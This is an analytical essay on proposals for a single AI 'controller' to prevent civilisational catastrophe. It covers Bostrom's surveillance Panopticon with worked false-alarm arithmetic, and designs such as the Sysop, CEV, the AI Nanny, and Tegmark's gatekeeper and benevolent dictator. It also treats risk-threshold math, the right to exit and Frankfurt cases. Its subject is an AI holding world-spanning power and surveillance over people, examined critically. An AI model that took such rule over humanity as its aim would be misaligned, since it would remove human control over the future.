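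Censoring dangerous knowledge would be a stopgap at best, as Bostrom argues, because other people can rediscover whatever the censor hides. The controller also has to know what to look for, ideally before anybody has made it, but a complete list of recipes for mass destruction would be extremely dangerous if it leaked.

Where production has a bottleneck, the controller can monitor the bottleneck and leave most people alone. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could synthesise DNA to order, instead of everyone being able to buy a synthesis machine. Laboratories could also screen their staff more closely while a dangerous technique still required specialists. He sees two weaknesses in existing screening. Dangerous people can look for a country with laxer rules, and the rules concentrate on microbe samples, although information and technology increasingly matter more. The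 controller could fix the first weakness by applying the same rules everywhere, but it would still face the second.

A rival AI project combines both kinds of target. A very large data centre is visible, like a reactor, but a finished model is a file that people can copy. If its developers release it openly, shutting down the data centre won't stop others from running it. The controller would have to act before the release or monitor every computer able to run the model.

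### The freedom tag

If a threat has no bottleneck, the controller may have to watch everybody. Bostrom describes how this could work in a scenario he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a human "freedom officer" reviews the recording and can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send an inspector, police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both AI and humans monitor the officers.

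Bostrom calculates that if the price of the system fell to about US$140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. For 8 billion people, that comes to $1.12 trillion a year. He does not predict the actual cost, but he thinks the system might pay for itself by reducing crime.

Bostrom gave the tag an Orwellian name on purpose, and he has serious reservations about it. Despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on every part of life. People who believed everything they did was recorded might become guarded and conventional. Bostrom does not judge whether such surveillance would be desirable overall. His argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns.

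Bostrom rejects the idea that the world could wait to build the system until it was needed, because building it would take years and a dangerous discovery might come with only hours or days of warning. A government could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, but Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it to impose totalitarian rule.

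### When almost everyone flagged is innocent

The system would also have to pick out very few people from a very large population. Suppose that 80 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass destruction, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags one innocent person in 100,000. It would flag about 79 plotters and 80,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 1,000 would be a plotter.

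If plotters make up a share *b* of the population, and the detector catches a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, then the share of flagged people who are plotters is *sb*/(*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Here *b* is one in 100 million, and the false-alarm rate *f* is 1,000 times larger, at one in 100,000.

| Detector | Innocents flagged | Innocents per plotter flagged | Chance of missing at least one plotter |
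|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | about 1,000 | 55% |
| Catches 99.99%, wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | about 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1 in 10 million | 800 | about 10 | 55% |
| First detector, plus a second check that catches 99% and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 | 80 | about 1 | 80% |

The last column assumes that each miss is independent of the others. Catching more plotters is vital if one attacker could devastate the world, but it does almost nothing to protect innocent people from false alarms. Reducing false alarms spares them but stops no more attacks. The second check clears nearly all the innocent people but lets more plotters through. It works this well only if it doesn't repeat the first detector's mistakes, and both might flag a vaccine researcher whose work resembles weapon-making.

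The real results could be worse than those in the table. With only 80 plotters in the world, nobody could properly test whether the detector caught 99 per cent of them. The figures also cover only one round of screening. If the tags reassessed everybody each day and made new errors at the same rate, they would produce about 29 million false alarms a year.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that punishment cannot deter. If 8,000 of them took up a newly easy weapon, the first detector would flag about 10 innocent people for every plotter, a much better ratio than before, but it would miss about 80 plotters.

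The harm done by a false alarm depends on how the controller responds. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing 100 innocent people for every genuine plotter. Acting on the first detector's alarms would mean jailing 1,000 for every plotter. If the 80,000 innocent people it flags were each jailed for a year, they would lose 80,000 years of freedom in total. If they were each questioned for an hour instead, they would lose about nine years in total. But a plotter might lie successfully, so questioning is safe only if it is effective or the controller can keep checking.

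As another mild measure, the controller could bar people it weakly suspects from dangerous equipment, but this helps only if the equipment is scarce. It could require tags only for people on a list of heightened concern, but it would then need another way to identify them. Bostrom also suggests showing anonymised footage to 100 random citizens and passing the case to the authorities only if at least 10 of them think it needs investigation. The controller's rules on when to intervene would have to set how much suspicion justifies each response.

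### Whether the world is vulnerable in this way

Nielsen notes that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it covers all possible future technologies. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to arise, even under semi-anarchic conditions. He thinks many people who work on advanced technology assume a friendly world without arguing for it.

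One argument for a friendly world is that if an easy route to ruin existed, somebody or something would have stumbled on it already. Nielsen replies that accidental discovery covers only a tiny fraction of what is possible, whereas people who understand a subject can search it deliberately. He adds that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings, so a black ball in one society might be a grey ball in another. Fire, for example, is less of a threat to a town with fire-resistant materials and a fire service.

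Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that universal surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient, because good enough vaccines or protective equipment could also deal with an engineered pathogen, and a state with total surveillance might not use it to stop one. A commenter on the essay replied that a Type-1 vulnerability is defined as one that devastates civilisation by default, so the definition already assumes that masks and vaccines are not enough. The reply is correct, but it makes the case for surveillance depend on whether any real technology fits the definition, and nobody has shown that one does. Brewer (2022) concludes in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* that universal surveillance is not a good idea as things stand, which is compatible with Bostrom's conditional argument.

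The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that people can locate black balls and leave them in the urn. A controller would need something like this map to know what to look for. Ćirković answers doubts about feasibility by pointing out that experts have often wrongly declared things impossible. But the map could be dangerous because, as Bostrom notes, assessing risks can produce information that helps attackers.

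Ćirković's other concern is that oppressive surveillance could radicalise people and so enlarge the apocalyptic residual. His main example is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after persecution during China's Cultural Revolution. The mechanism is plausible, but the example does not show how strong it is. With the 99 per cent detector, surveillance would have to multiply the number of plotters by 100 before as many got through as with no detector. The effect would matter more if detection were poor, or if surveillance radicalised the system's own operators. Ćirković accepts that something like the High-tech Panopticon might be necessary if the world turned out to be unlucky enough.

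### The watching apparatus as a weapon

Tabarrok also argues that the surveillance state would be a grave danger even if preventing catastrophe were all that mattered. He thinks a state that could watch everyone might create pandemics to stay in power. He says governments often serve small groups at the public's expense, as with farm subsidies. He compares the surveillance state to an AI that receives most of what humans see and hear and can send armed soldiers after anyone it considers dangerous. He claims that AI safety researchers all agree such an AI would be a disaster.

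Another commenter objected that Tabarrok had no evidence of such agreement, and that many researchers would expect a good future to include an aligned superintelligence that had this access or could get it. Tabarrok conceded that he had no survey, but said the claim that a properly aligned superintelligence would use surveillance well is nearly empty, because "properly aligned" already guarantees it. He is right that the claim assumes away the danger.

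Bostrom's typology supports part of the objection. In a note, he imagines rulers who would kill much of their own population to keep power. Today this would usually backfire by provoking revolts and wrecking the economy. An AI police force and robot workers could remove both restraints, and he classifies the result as a special case of a Type-2a vulnerability. He adds that the same technology might weaken the motive for mass killing, since a ruler could then stay in power without it and provide a high standard of living for everyone. But a weaker motive for mass killing is no reason to expect less oppression.

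Bostrom also argues that a surveillance system built carefully in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by forestalling a worse system that people would otherwise build in a crisis. He suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before it operates, and showing each official only the information they legitimately need. Nielsen proposes looking for "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks while protecting liberty at least as well as it is protected today. He notes that most existing surveillance has little outside oversight, rarely divides the work among bodies with different motives, and often faces no effective competition. He finds this encouraging because it leaves many obvious improvements to try.

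Those improvements are harder to make under a single controller, because they rely on people it cannot overrule. Requiring five independent keyholders restrains the controller only as long as it cannot take the keys or build a second system that does not need them.

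## Designs for a controller that limits itself

Since nobody outside a controller can restrain it, several writers have tried to design an AI that would hold supreme power but use only some of it. Most of these designs are meant to leave people largely alone, but they differ widely in what the AI would forbid, who would write its rules and whether its rule would ever end.

### The Sysop

Yudkowsky's Sysop would stop people from violating each other's boundaries. The glossary of his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* describes a friendly AI as one that does what you ask, as long as the request hurts nobody else or concerns only your own matter, space or property. It causes no involuntary pain, death or alteration, and it does not violate anyone's personal environment. A Sysop that held everybody to this standard would let people do what they liked with their own things, but would stop them from doing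 anything to others without consent. Yudkowsky later wrote that he used to be a "protected memory" libertarian, who ruled out even the smallest non-consensual touch. The phrase refers to how operating systems stop one program from writing into another's memory.

The standard is easy to state, but it works only once somebody has settled what belongs to whom, and enforcing it takes a great deal of power. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* describes a superintelligence with absolute control, based on the author's memory, more than 20 years later, of hearing Yudkowsky present the idea to five people in about 2001. The description fits the design, since a Sysop could hardly guarantee that nobody ever crossed a boundary unless it could act on both sides of it.

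In an old mailing-list exchange, *Post Singularity Earth*, a critic assumed that a Sysop, or single AI controller, would have to steer the development of the minds under it, and guessed that this would use about 90 per cent of available resources. A defender called steering minds "pure evil and grossly unnecessary", and added that losing those resources would make little difference because the solar system holds enough matter for a civilisation to do an enormous amount of computing with the remaining tenth. The defender did not explain how a Sysop could stop every dangerous plan without following people's thoughts closely.

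### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

By 2004 Yudkowsky no longer wanted to write the rules himself. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He proposed instead that the first superintelligence work out what humanity would want on reflection and act on that. He called this *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV).

Yudkowsky explains "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take A, but his volition is to have B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. CEV applies the same idea to everybody and to much harder questions.

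1. The AI models people's minds, in as much detail as the question needs.
2. It estimates what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". The last condition brings in how people influence one another.
3. It checks how far to trust the estimate. *Spread* means that a person's future wishes are unpredictable, *muddle* means that they contradict one another, and *distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.
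4. It looks for wishes that agree across many people. This is not a simple majority vote, because a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.
5. It acts where there is enough agreement. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, it does not guess, but leaves the problem pending, calls a programmer or shuts down.

The fifth step sets a lower bar for preventing things than for promoting them. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we could not understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

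CEV can act only if people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky expects that many disagreements would disappear if people had the facts right. He also thinks kind wishes reinforce each other in a way that hateful ones don't, because people who love everyone want much the same thing, while enemies want opposite things. This is a hopeful guess, and he accepts that humanity might want nothing coherent at all.

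He gives seven aims for the project:

- **Defend humans, the future of humankind, and humane nature.** "Humane" here means what people wish they were. He wants to protect liberty and mischief as well as lives, and warns against *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots keep people from all harm and care nothing for their freedom.
- **Encapsulate moral growth.** Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and some practices of today may look as bad later. An AI should not freeze current morality.
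- **Spare humankind from regretting the programmers' choices forever.** If people's extrapolated wishes are against having CEV at all, it replaces itself or shuts down.
- **Avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind.** The programmers deserve no bigger vote than anyone else.
- **Give people no motive to fight over the initial design.** A system that takes everyone into account leaves its builders less to gain by being first.
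- **Keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny.** As people grew wiser, their actual decisions would match their volitions more closely, and CEV would gradually turn into direct voting.
- **Help people.**

Some of these aims conflict. A civilisation that has grown morally may do things its ancestors would hate, and Yudkowsky says something about the far future is guaranteed to horrify us. He therefore considers a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. Programmers could switch the system off before its final launch but could not steer it. He would allow them about three attempts at a starting design. Because different designs might settle into different results, this would still give the programmers some influence over the future, which he puts at 1.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 3).

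Yudkowsky also describes a way people might choose to live under CEV, with universal background rules that are more like laws of nature than legal regulations and few enough for anyone to learn. He leaves these rules out of the starting design because he might be wrong about them and they would be hard to remove. Within two days of writing the paper, he had come to treat the conditions for agreement in the last two steps above as optional, because he worried that a constant need for compromise would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt.

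A controller built on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would limit itself only if humanity's extrapolated wishes were for it to do so, and it is disputed whether those wishes would really be anyone's own. Yudkowsky guesses that they would be for emergency first aid, not for a machine that does humanity's work or decides its future.

He has since given up on building anything of the kind soon. In "AGI Ruin", a 2022 essay, he wrote that CEV was far out of reach for a first attempt at AGI, and he now campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. He thinks anybody who tried to build a superintelligence with today's methods would fail to give it any such goal, not that CEV would be a bad outcome.

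### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a controller meant to be temporary. He argued that nobody knew how to build Yudkowsky's kind of AI, that nobody could halt technology, and that ever smaller groups would be able to do ever greater damage. His machine would keep the world under control while people worked out how to create a superintelligence well. It would be only mildly superhuman, with a lead over humans that he compared to humans' lead over apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, command a massive force of robots, and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems.

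Its built-in goals would include:

- strong inhibitions against changing its own goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- a mandate to hand over the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common goods such as food, water and housing;
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do all this;
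- a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance;
- a mandate to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals.

This is a much bigger job than preventing catastrophe. An AI that must help to end scarcity has to judge who should get housing and where. The rule about majorities also protects people only when a "strong majority" would object. If that means two thirds, the Nanny could do something that 60 per cent of humanity would hate, and almost anything to a group of a million people if the rest of the world didn't mind.

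The ending is also odd, because the AI must cede control to another AI, not to people, even though Goertzel compares it to a nanny who watches over children and then leaves. He calls the 200-year figure somewhat arbitrary, and says that people could launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries if the hard problems were still unsolved. The abstract of his journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, goes further and allows for a Nanny that holds off superintelligence "eternally". Until the handover, the Nanny would have to permit research on its successor while preventing anything that threatened its control, and a promising successor would be such a threat.

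Goertzel answers many objections. One is that power would corrupt the AI, and he replies, much as Yudkowsky did in 2001, that this is a fact about human psychology. Another is that the builders would secretly program the AI to obey them. He replies that outsiders who suspected this might capture the builders and torture them for the password, and that an open, international project would lower the risk. A third is that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after launch, when it was too late to undo anything, and his whole answer is "Oops." He claims only that he hasn't seen a less odious realistic alternative, not that the plan is safe or even attractive.

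Goertzel's case depends heavily on a Nanny being much easier to build than a superintelligence that stays friendly. According to the Alignment Forum's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Goertzel has a point that a machine that hardly modifies itself avoids the problem of keeping its goals stable while it redesigns its own mind. But it would still have to understand what billions of people would oppose and apply the word "threaten" as its makers intended. Those are large parts of the alignment problem, and a machine that already controlled the world's robots would leave little room for trial and error.

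Goertzel now argues for almost the opposite arrangement. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he rejects both a pause in AI development and an American lead in it. He wants AGI to run on a decentralised network with no central owner, governed by what he calls a "constitutional collective" instead of a single sovereign. He has spent years building such a system, so he has an interest in the matter, but he admits it has weaknesses. Terrorists might be able to design a devastating pathogen with an AI only a tenth as capable as the network, a determined state might rebuild the network's advantages for itself, and rich participants might take control of its governance. Goertzel doesn't discuss the Nanny in this post, so it is unclear whether he would fall back on one if decentralisation failed.

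### Gatekeepers, gods and private worlds

The physicist Max Tegmark sketched three controllers in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, as scenarios to compare rather than proposals. His *gatekeeper* is the most limited design. Its one goal is to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence, with as little interference as possible. It would not stop a war or a plague, and it would hold back technology for as long as it lasted.

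The *protector god* looks after human happiness but hides so well that many people doubt it exists. It intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of being in control, and it has to let some preventable suffering happen to stay hidden. The *benevolent dictator* rules openly. It divides the Earth into sectors for different ways of life, such as religious devotion, art or pleasure, and people can move between them. Some rules apply everywhere, including bans on harming others, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence, and each sector adds its own. The dictator watches everybody closely enough to enforce both sets of rules.

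Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, suggested in *Personal Universes* (2019) giving each person a separate simulated world, run by an AI that follows only that person's values. Nobody would then have to merge the conflicting wishes of billions of people, which is the hardest part of CEV. The simulations would still run on physical machines, so somebody would have to own, protect and divide up the hardware.

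Bostrom's nearly undetectable enforcer is more a possibility than a design, since he doesn't specify its background conditions beyond security and perhaps "other minimal governmental tasks". He adds that such an AI might deliberately increase diversity among the people under it if that served its goals, which would go beyond protecting them. The enforcer's near-invisibility also conflicts with Yudkowsky's wish for background rules that people can understand and predict, because people can't plan around or object to a rule they don't know exists.

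| Design | What it forbids | What it leaves alone | Who sets its rules | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Harm to others, or intrusion on what is theirs, without consent | Whatever you do with your own body and property | Its programmers | No date; the case for it lapses if independent superintelligences pose no danger |
| Coherent Extrapolated Volition | Whatever people's extrapolated wishes agree in forbidding | Matters on which those wishes diverge | Everyone alive, through a procedure that programmers choose | When people are wise enough for direct voting, or when their extrapolated wishes reject it |
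| AI Nanny | Technologies that threaten its work | Unclear, since it also manages health and scarcity | Its builders, with a check for strong majorities | Handover to a smarter AI within 200 years; one version may be permanent |
| Gatekeeper | Rival superintelligences | Everything else, including wars | Its builders | Never |
| Protector god | No published rules | People's sense of running their own lives | Its builders | No end given |
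| Benevolent dictator | Harm, weapons, rival superintelligences, breaches of sector rules | The choice of sector | The AI | No end given |
| Personal Universes | Interference between worlds | Everything inside your own world | Each person, for their own world | No end given |
| Undetectable enforcer | Breaches of security and perhaps other minimal conditions | Daily life | Not specified | No end given |

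Only CEV and the Nanny include a way for the AI's rule to end, and in both the AI would judge when to end it. Whether any of these limits would last for centuries is a separate question.

Tegmark and Yampolskiy have also grown warier of superintelligence. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, called for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Yampolskiy argues that people could not control a superintelligence at all.

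### The threshold rule

The more limited designs have a common core, which is to act against catastrophe and otherwise hold back. None of their authors turns this into a number, but the natural way to do so is:

intervene against an act *a* only if P(catastrophe | *a*) > *t*

Here P(catastrophe | *a*) is the controller's estimate of the chance that act *a* leads to catastrophe, and *t* is a fixed threshold. A high threshold leaves people a lot of freedom. But the rule applies to each act separately, while civilisation faces the combined risk of all of them.

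Suppose that 10,000 laboratories each run a project with a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the threshold is 0.1 per cent. Every project passes easily. If the risks are independent, the chance that none causes a catastrophe is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 63 per cent.

If *N* dangerous acts each carry a risk *p*, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In the worst case, every act sits right at the risk threshold *t*. Keeping the total below a small limit *R* then requires *t* to be no higher than roughly *R*/*N*, so doubling the number of dangerous acts roughly halves the highest threshold allowed.

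| Number of projects | Total risk if each carries 0.01% | Threshold that keeps total risk to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 in 1 million |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 1 in 10 million |

A limit of 1 per cent is not very safe either if it applies to each year separately, because it adds up to a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe over a century. To keep the risk to 1 per cent over the whole century, with 10,000 new projects a year, the controller would have to limit each project's risk to about one in 100 million. It might then have to forbid a good deal of ordinary biology and chemistry. People would lose freedoms because more people were doing the same things, even though those things were no more dangerous than before.

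The 63 per cent figure assumes that the projects' risks are independent. If all 10,000 projects depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether a certain kind of pathogen can exist, they might all be safe or all be deadly, and the total risk could be as low as 0.01 per cent. It could also exceed 63 per cent if each project would fail in circumstances where the others would not. A controller that understood these connections could sometimes be more lenient, but identifying them would require studying everybody's projects together.

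The controller could also ration risk instead of using a fixed threshold. With a total risk allowance of 1 per cent, it could let 100 of the 10,000 projects go ahead, whereas a threshold of one in a million would stop them all. This preserves more freedom, but the controller has to choose the 100. It might hold a lottery or an auction, or pick the projects it considers most valuable. Each method favours different people, and the goal of preventing catastrophe doesn't determine which one to use.

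Very low thresholds also require implausibly accurate risk estimates. Suppose the controller misjudges one act in 10,000, and each misjudged act has a 1 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. Then even an act that looks harmless carries a one-in-a-million risk, the most that the threshold for 10,000 projects allows. The controller would have to forbid nearly everything or understate its uncertainty.

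The rule seems to need two changes. First, the controller should compare the chance of catastrophe if an act goes ahead with the chance if it doesn't, because a vaccine laboratory, for example, might create a small risk of an accident while preventing a larger risk of a pandemic. Second, the controller has to judge whole plans, because people could divide a project with a 1 per cent risk into 10,000 steps that each add a risk of about one in a million. Judging whole plans requires knowing what people intend to do next.

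### Cruelty below the threshold

The rule also does not cover terrible acts that fall short of a catastrophe. If a controller used Bostrom's definition of devastation as its test, a ruler could murder a billion people without meeting it, provided that the economy held up, because a billion is less than 15 per cent of the world's population. A lower threshold would help, but any threshold high enough to be called a catastrophe would still permit some cruelty.

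A community of 5,000 people might beat members who break its rules and forbid girls to read. If it threatened nobody outside, a controller following the threshold rule would leave it alone, and so would the gatekeeper. The Sysop would stop the beatings if they were involuntary, but it would have to decide whether someone raised to accept a beating has consented to it. Deciding whether a ban on reading violates a girl's "personal environment" would be harder still. The benevolent dictator's ban on harm would apply, but the dictator could enforce it only by watching what happened inside homes.

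CEV would follow humanity's extrapolated wishes, which might not protect other conscious beings. Yudkowsky considers a world in which 80 per cent of people remain selfish even after extrapolation. They might approve a rule that lets anybody with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them, because the rule would not harm the 80 per cent themselves. He calls this a real possibility but declines to forbid it in advance, because he thinks that programmers who imposed their own bill of rights would be taking over the world. The problem is more acute in Personal Universes. If the inhabitants of somebody's private world can suffer, its owner is free to tyrannize them, and a controller would have to inspect every private world to protect them.

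So a controller has to choose between tolerating cruelty and making moral judgments about how people live. The usual compromise is to let communities run themselves but guarantee that anyone can leave.

### The right to leave

The philosopher Robert Nozick worked out this idea in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people differ too much for any one kind of community to be best for all of them. Utopia should therefore be a framework in which people found communities, try to attract members and leave when they find something better. The only thing they may not do is force their utopia on others. A community can be communist, monastic or strictly hierarchical, and its members can accept restrictions that a state would have no right to impose.

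Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which anyone can imagine a new world and move there, and everyone in that world can do the same. The only stable worlds are those whose members cannot imagine a better one that others would also stay in. Communities then have a reason to treat people well, because they would otherwise lose them. He recognises that in the real world, moving is difficult and people don't know all their options. Some communities would also try to invade their neighbours or stop members from leaving. He allows for a central authority to prevent this and to settle disputes, but leaves open what form it should take.

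A controller could stop any community from locking its members in, but a right to leave requires more than that. People in the community of 5,000 have to know that other places exist, be able to travel, and find somewhere that will accept them. They may also have to give up their families and everything they own. If the controller does nothing about these obstacles, the right does little for the people who need it most. If it pays for travel, brings in information and forbids communities to punish the relatives of those who leave, it interferes in the internal life of every community on Earth.

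The threat of leaving also protects only people the community wants to keep. A majority that despises a minority may be glad to see it leave, and could use mistreatment as an easy way to drive it out.

Children are a harder case, and more than two billion people are under 18. A small child can't choose to leave, and an older one may never have heard of anywhere else. Nozick thought there had to be some way to inform young people about the alternatives, but their parents' community may exist precisely to shield them from such knowledge. The controller could require outside schooling, which would override the parents, or wait until the children are 16, when the community will have had 16 years to shape what they want.

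Yudkowsky raises a similar problem about infants. A baby's own wishes might include nothing about growing up to be human, because that idea comes from genes and parents, so an AI that extrapolated only those wishes could turn the baby into something very strange. He suggests that humanity might require a six-year-old to grow into an 18-year-old before making choices about what to become, and he uses this to argue against basing the AI on individual wishes alone. He also admits that a future civilisation might condemn him for it. A controller can't stay neutral about children, because leaving them to their parents is also a decision about who has authority over them.

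### Land and resources

The right to leave a community is of little use without somewhere to go. If other people own all the habitable land, anyone who leaves has to ask another community for admission. The Sysop's rule has the same problem, because "your own matter, space and property" is undefined until somebody decides who owns what.

A controller could accept the current division of land and wealth. That division is partly the result of conquest and theft, and in the past people sometimes reversed such results by force. A controller that suppressed all serious violence would prevent this, in effect guaranteeing the holdings of whoever was ahead when it took power. If it followed the threshold rule literally, it would allow small wars over land that couldn't escalate, although people would expect a guardian to stop them.

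Under Nozick's own theory, holdings are just if people acquired and exchanged them justly, and past injustices should be corrected. A controller that applied it would have to rule on centuries of claims. If the controller gave everyone equal shares instead, it would have to decide when to count the population. If it divided everything once, people born later would depend on what others left or gave them. Redividing as the population changed would let communities gain resources by having more children. A community that doubled every 30 years would be 1,024 times as large after three centuries and could claim a correspondingly larger share. To prevent that, the controller would have to limit either reproduction or each new person's share.

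A controller may decline to use its powers over taxation and territory, but it is still responsible for the resulting division, because nobody else can change that division against its will.

A group that flew beyond the controller's reach could build the weapons or the superintelligence that it exists to prevent, and come back with them. The controller would have to forbid the journey, send a copy of itself along, or accept the danger. Bostrom notes that in a divided world people can emigrate from a failing state, and more successful neighbours can serve as a model for reforming it. A good singleton might preserve some of this by keeping a variety of societies within its borders. People could then leave a bad community, but they would still have no way to escape the controller if it turned out to be bad.

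## Whether people under such a controller would be free

Even if a controller obeyed every limit built into it, people might still doubt that they were free, in either of two senses. *Free will* concerns whether a person's choices are their own, so that they deserve the credit or the blame. *Political freedom* concerns a person's relationship to those who have power over them. A person can have one without the other. A prisoner who refuses to inform on her friends makes a choice that is entirely her own, although she has very little political freedom. Somebody acting under hypnosis in a well-run democracy has political freedom but isn't making their own choices.

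### An intervener who never has to act

Most people assume that you are responsible for what you did only if you could have done something else. Philosophers call this the *principle of alternate possibilities*. It seems to imply that if a controller would stop every attempt to release a deadly pathogen, a biologist who decides not to release one deserves no credit, because she had no alternative.

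The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that the principle is false. In one of his examples, Jones has decided to do something for his own reasons, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics and obeys, the threat explains his act and he isn't responsible for it. But if he acts only on the reasons he already had, Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, even though the threat would have made him do it if those reasons hadn't.

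A critic could object that Jones might still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the story. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would prefer not to reveal this, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide otherwise, he will force the decision he wants with a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. But Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing.

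Jones could not have done otherwise, but he would have done the same thing for the same reasons without Black. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is fully responsible. In his view, having no alternative excuses people only when it is the sole reason they acted.

Frankfurt notes that a programmed machine could take Black's place, which brings the case very close to a controller that intervenes only against catastrophe. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defend an imaginary machine of this kind. Their "God Machine" monitors everybody's mental states. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it changes their mind within nanoseconds, without their noticing. It ignores petty theft, because Persson and Savulescu think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only by preventing a greater evil. They compare a person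 whose mind it has never changed to someone who happily stays in a room without checking the door, and so stays freely even if the door is locked.

Most of the controllers described so far would be less intrusive, because they would block outcomes without interfering with decisions. If a controller confiscates the biologist's samples, she has still decided to release them, and tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) draws this distinction using John Locke's example of a man in a locked room. He could not avoid staying, but he could have avoided *deciding* to stay, since he could have protested or tried the door. People under a controller that blocks only outcomes can likewise still decide either way, so their free will seems safe even if Frankfurt is wrong.

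### The main reply to Frankfurt

Frankfurt's case matters more for a controller that changes decisions. The best-known objection to it is a dilemma. To know when to act, Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, something had already fixed Jones's choice, and anyone who thinks responsibility requires an open future will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided the other way, so he had an alternative. Either way, Frankfurt has not described a person who is clearly both responsible and without an alternative.

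Derk Pereboom tried to avoid the dilemma with a different case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a strong moral reason came to mind. Nothing determines whether one will, and he might still cheat if one did. A device in his brain will make him cheat if such a reason occurs to him. None does, and he cheats without the device intervening. The device only has to detect a step Joe must take before he could choose honestly, so it doesn't need a sign that guarantees his choice. Joe seems responsible, yet he could not have chosen to be honest. Some critics reject this case too.

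Other critics say that Jones did have a small alternative, because he could have failed to make the decision *on his own*. Frankfurt's defenders answer that Jones would then have been Black's puppet, and that this alternative is too small to explain why he is responsible when he does decide on his own. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends the view that free will is compatible with determinism, but rejects Frankfurt's argument for it. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) holds that somebody who believes determinism destroys responsibility can still agree with Frankfurt that responsibility does not require control.

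The dilemma is a bigger problem for Frankfurt than for the hopeful claim. If the sign leaves Jones's decision open, he keeps his alternative. If the sign guarantees the decision, then whatever fixed it would have done so without Black, so Black isn't what deprives Jones of responsibility. So it is hard to see how a controller that never interferes with a person could make them less responsible, whichever side is right about the principle.

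### Who gets the credit

If the God Machine reverses a man's decision to kill, he deserves no credit for sparing his victim. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, a reply to the original proposal, points out that people under the machine seem unable to give themselves or others warranted praise for not committing grave wrongs. Suppose that 100 people consider murder and then drop the idea, 70 on their own and 30 because the machine intervened. All 100 might remember a change of heart, and nobody, including them, could tell who had really had one. A controller that enforces its rules by sending officers doesn't create this confusion.

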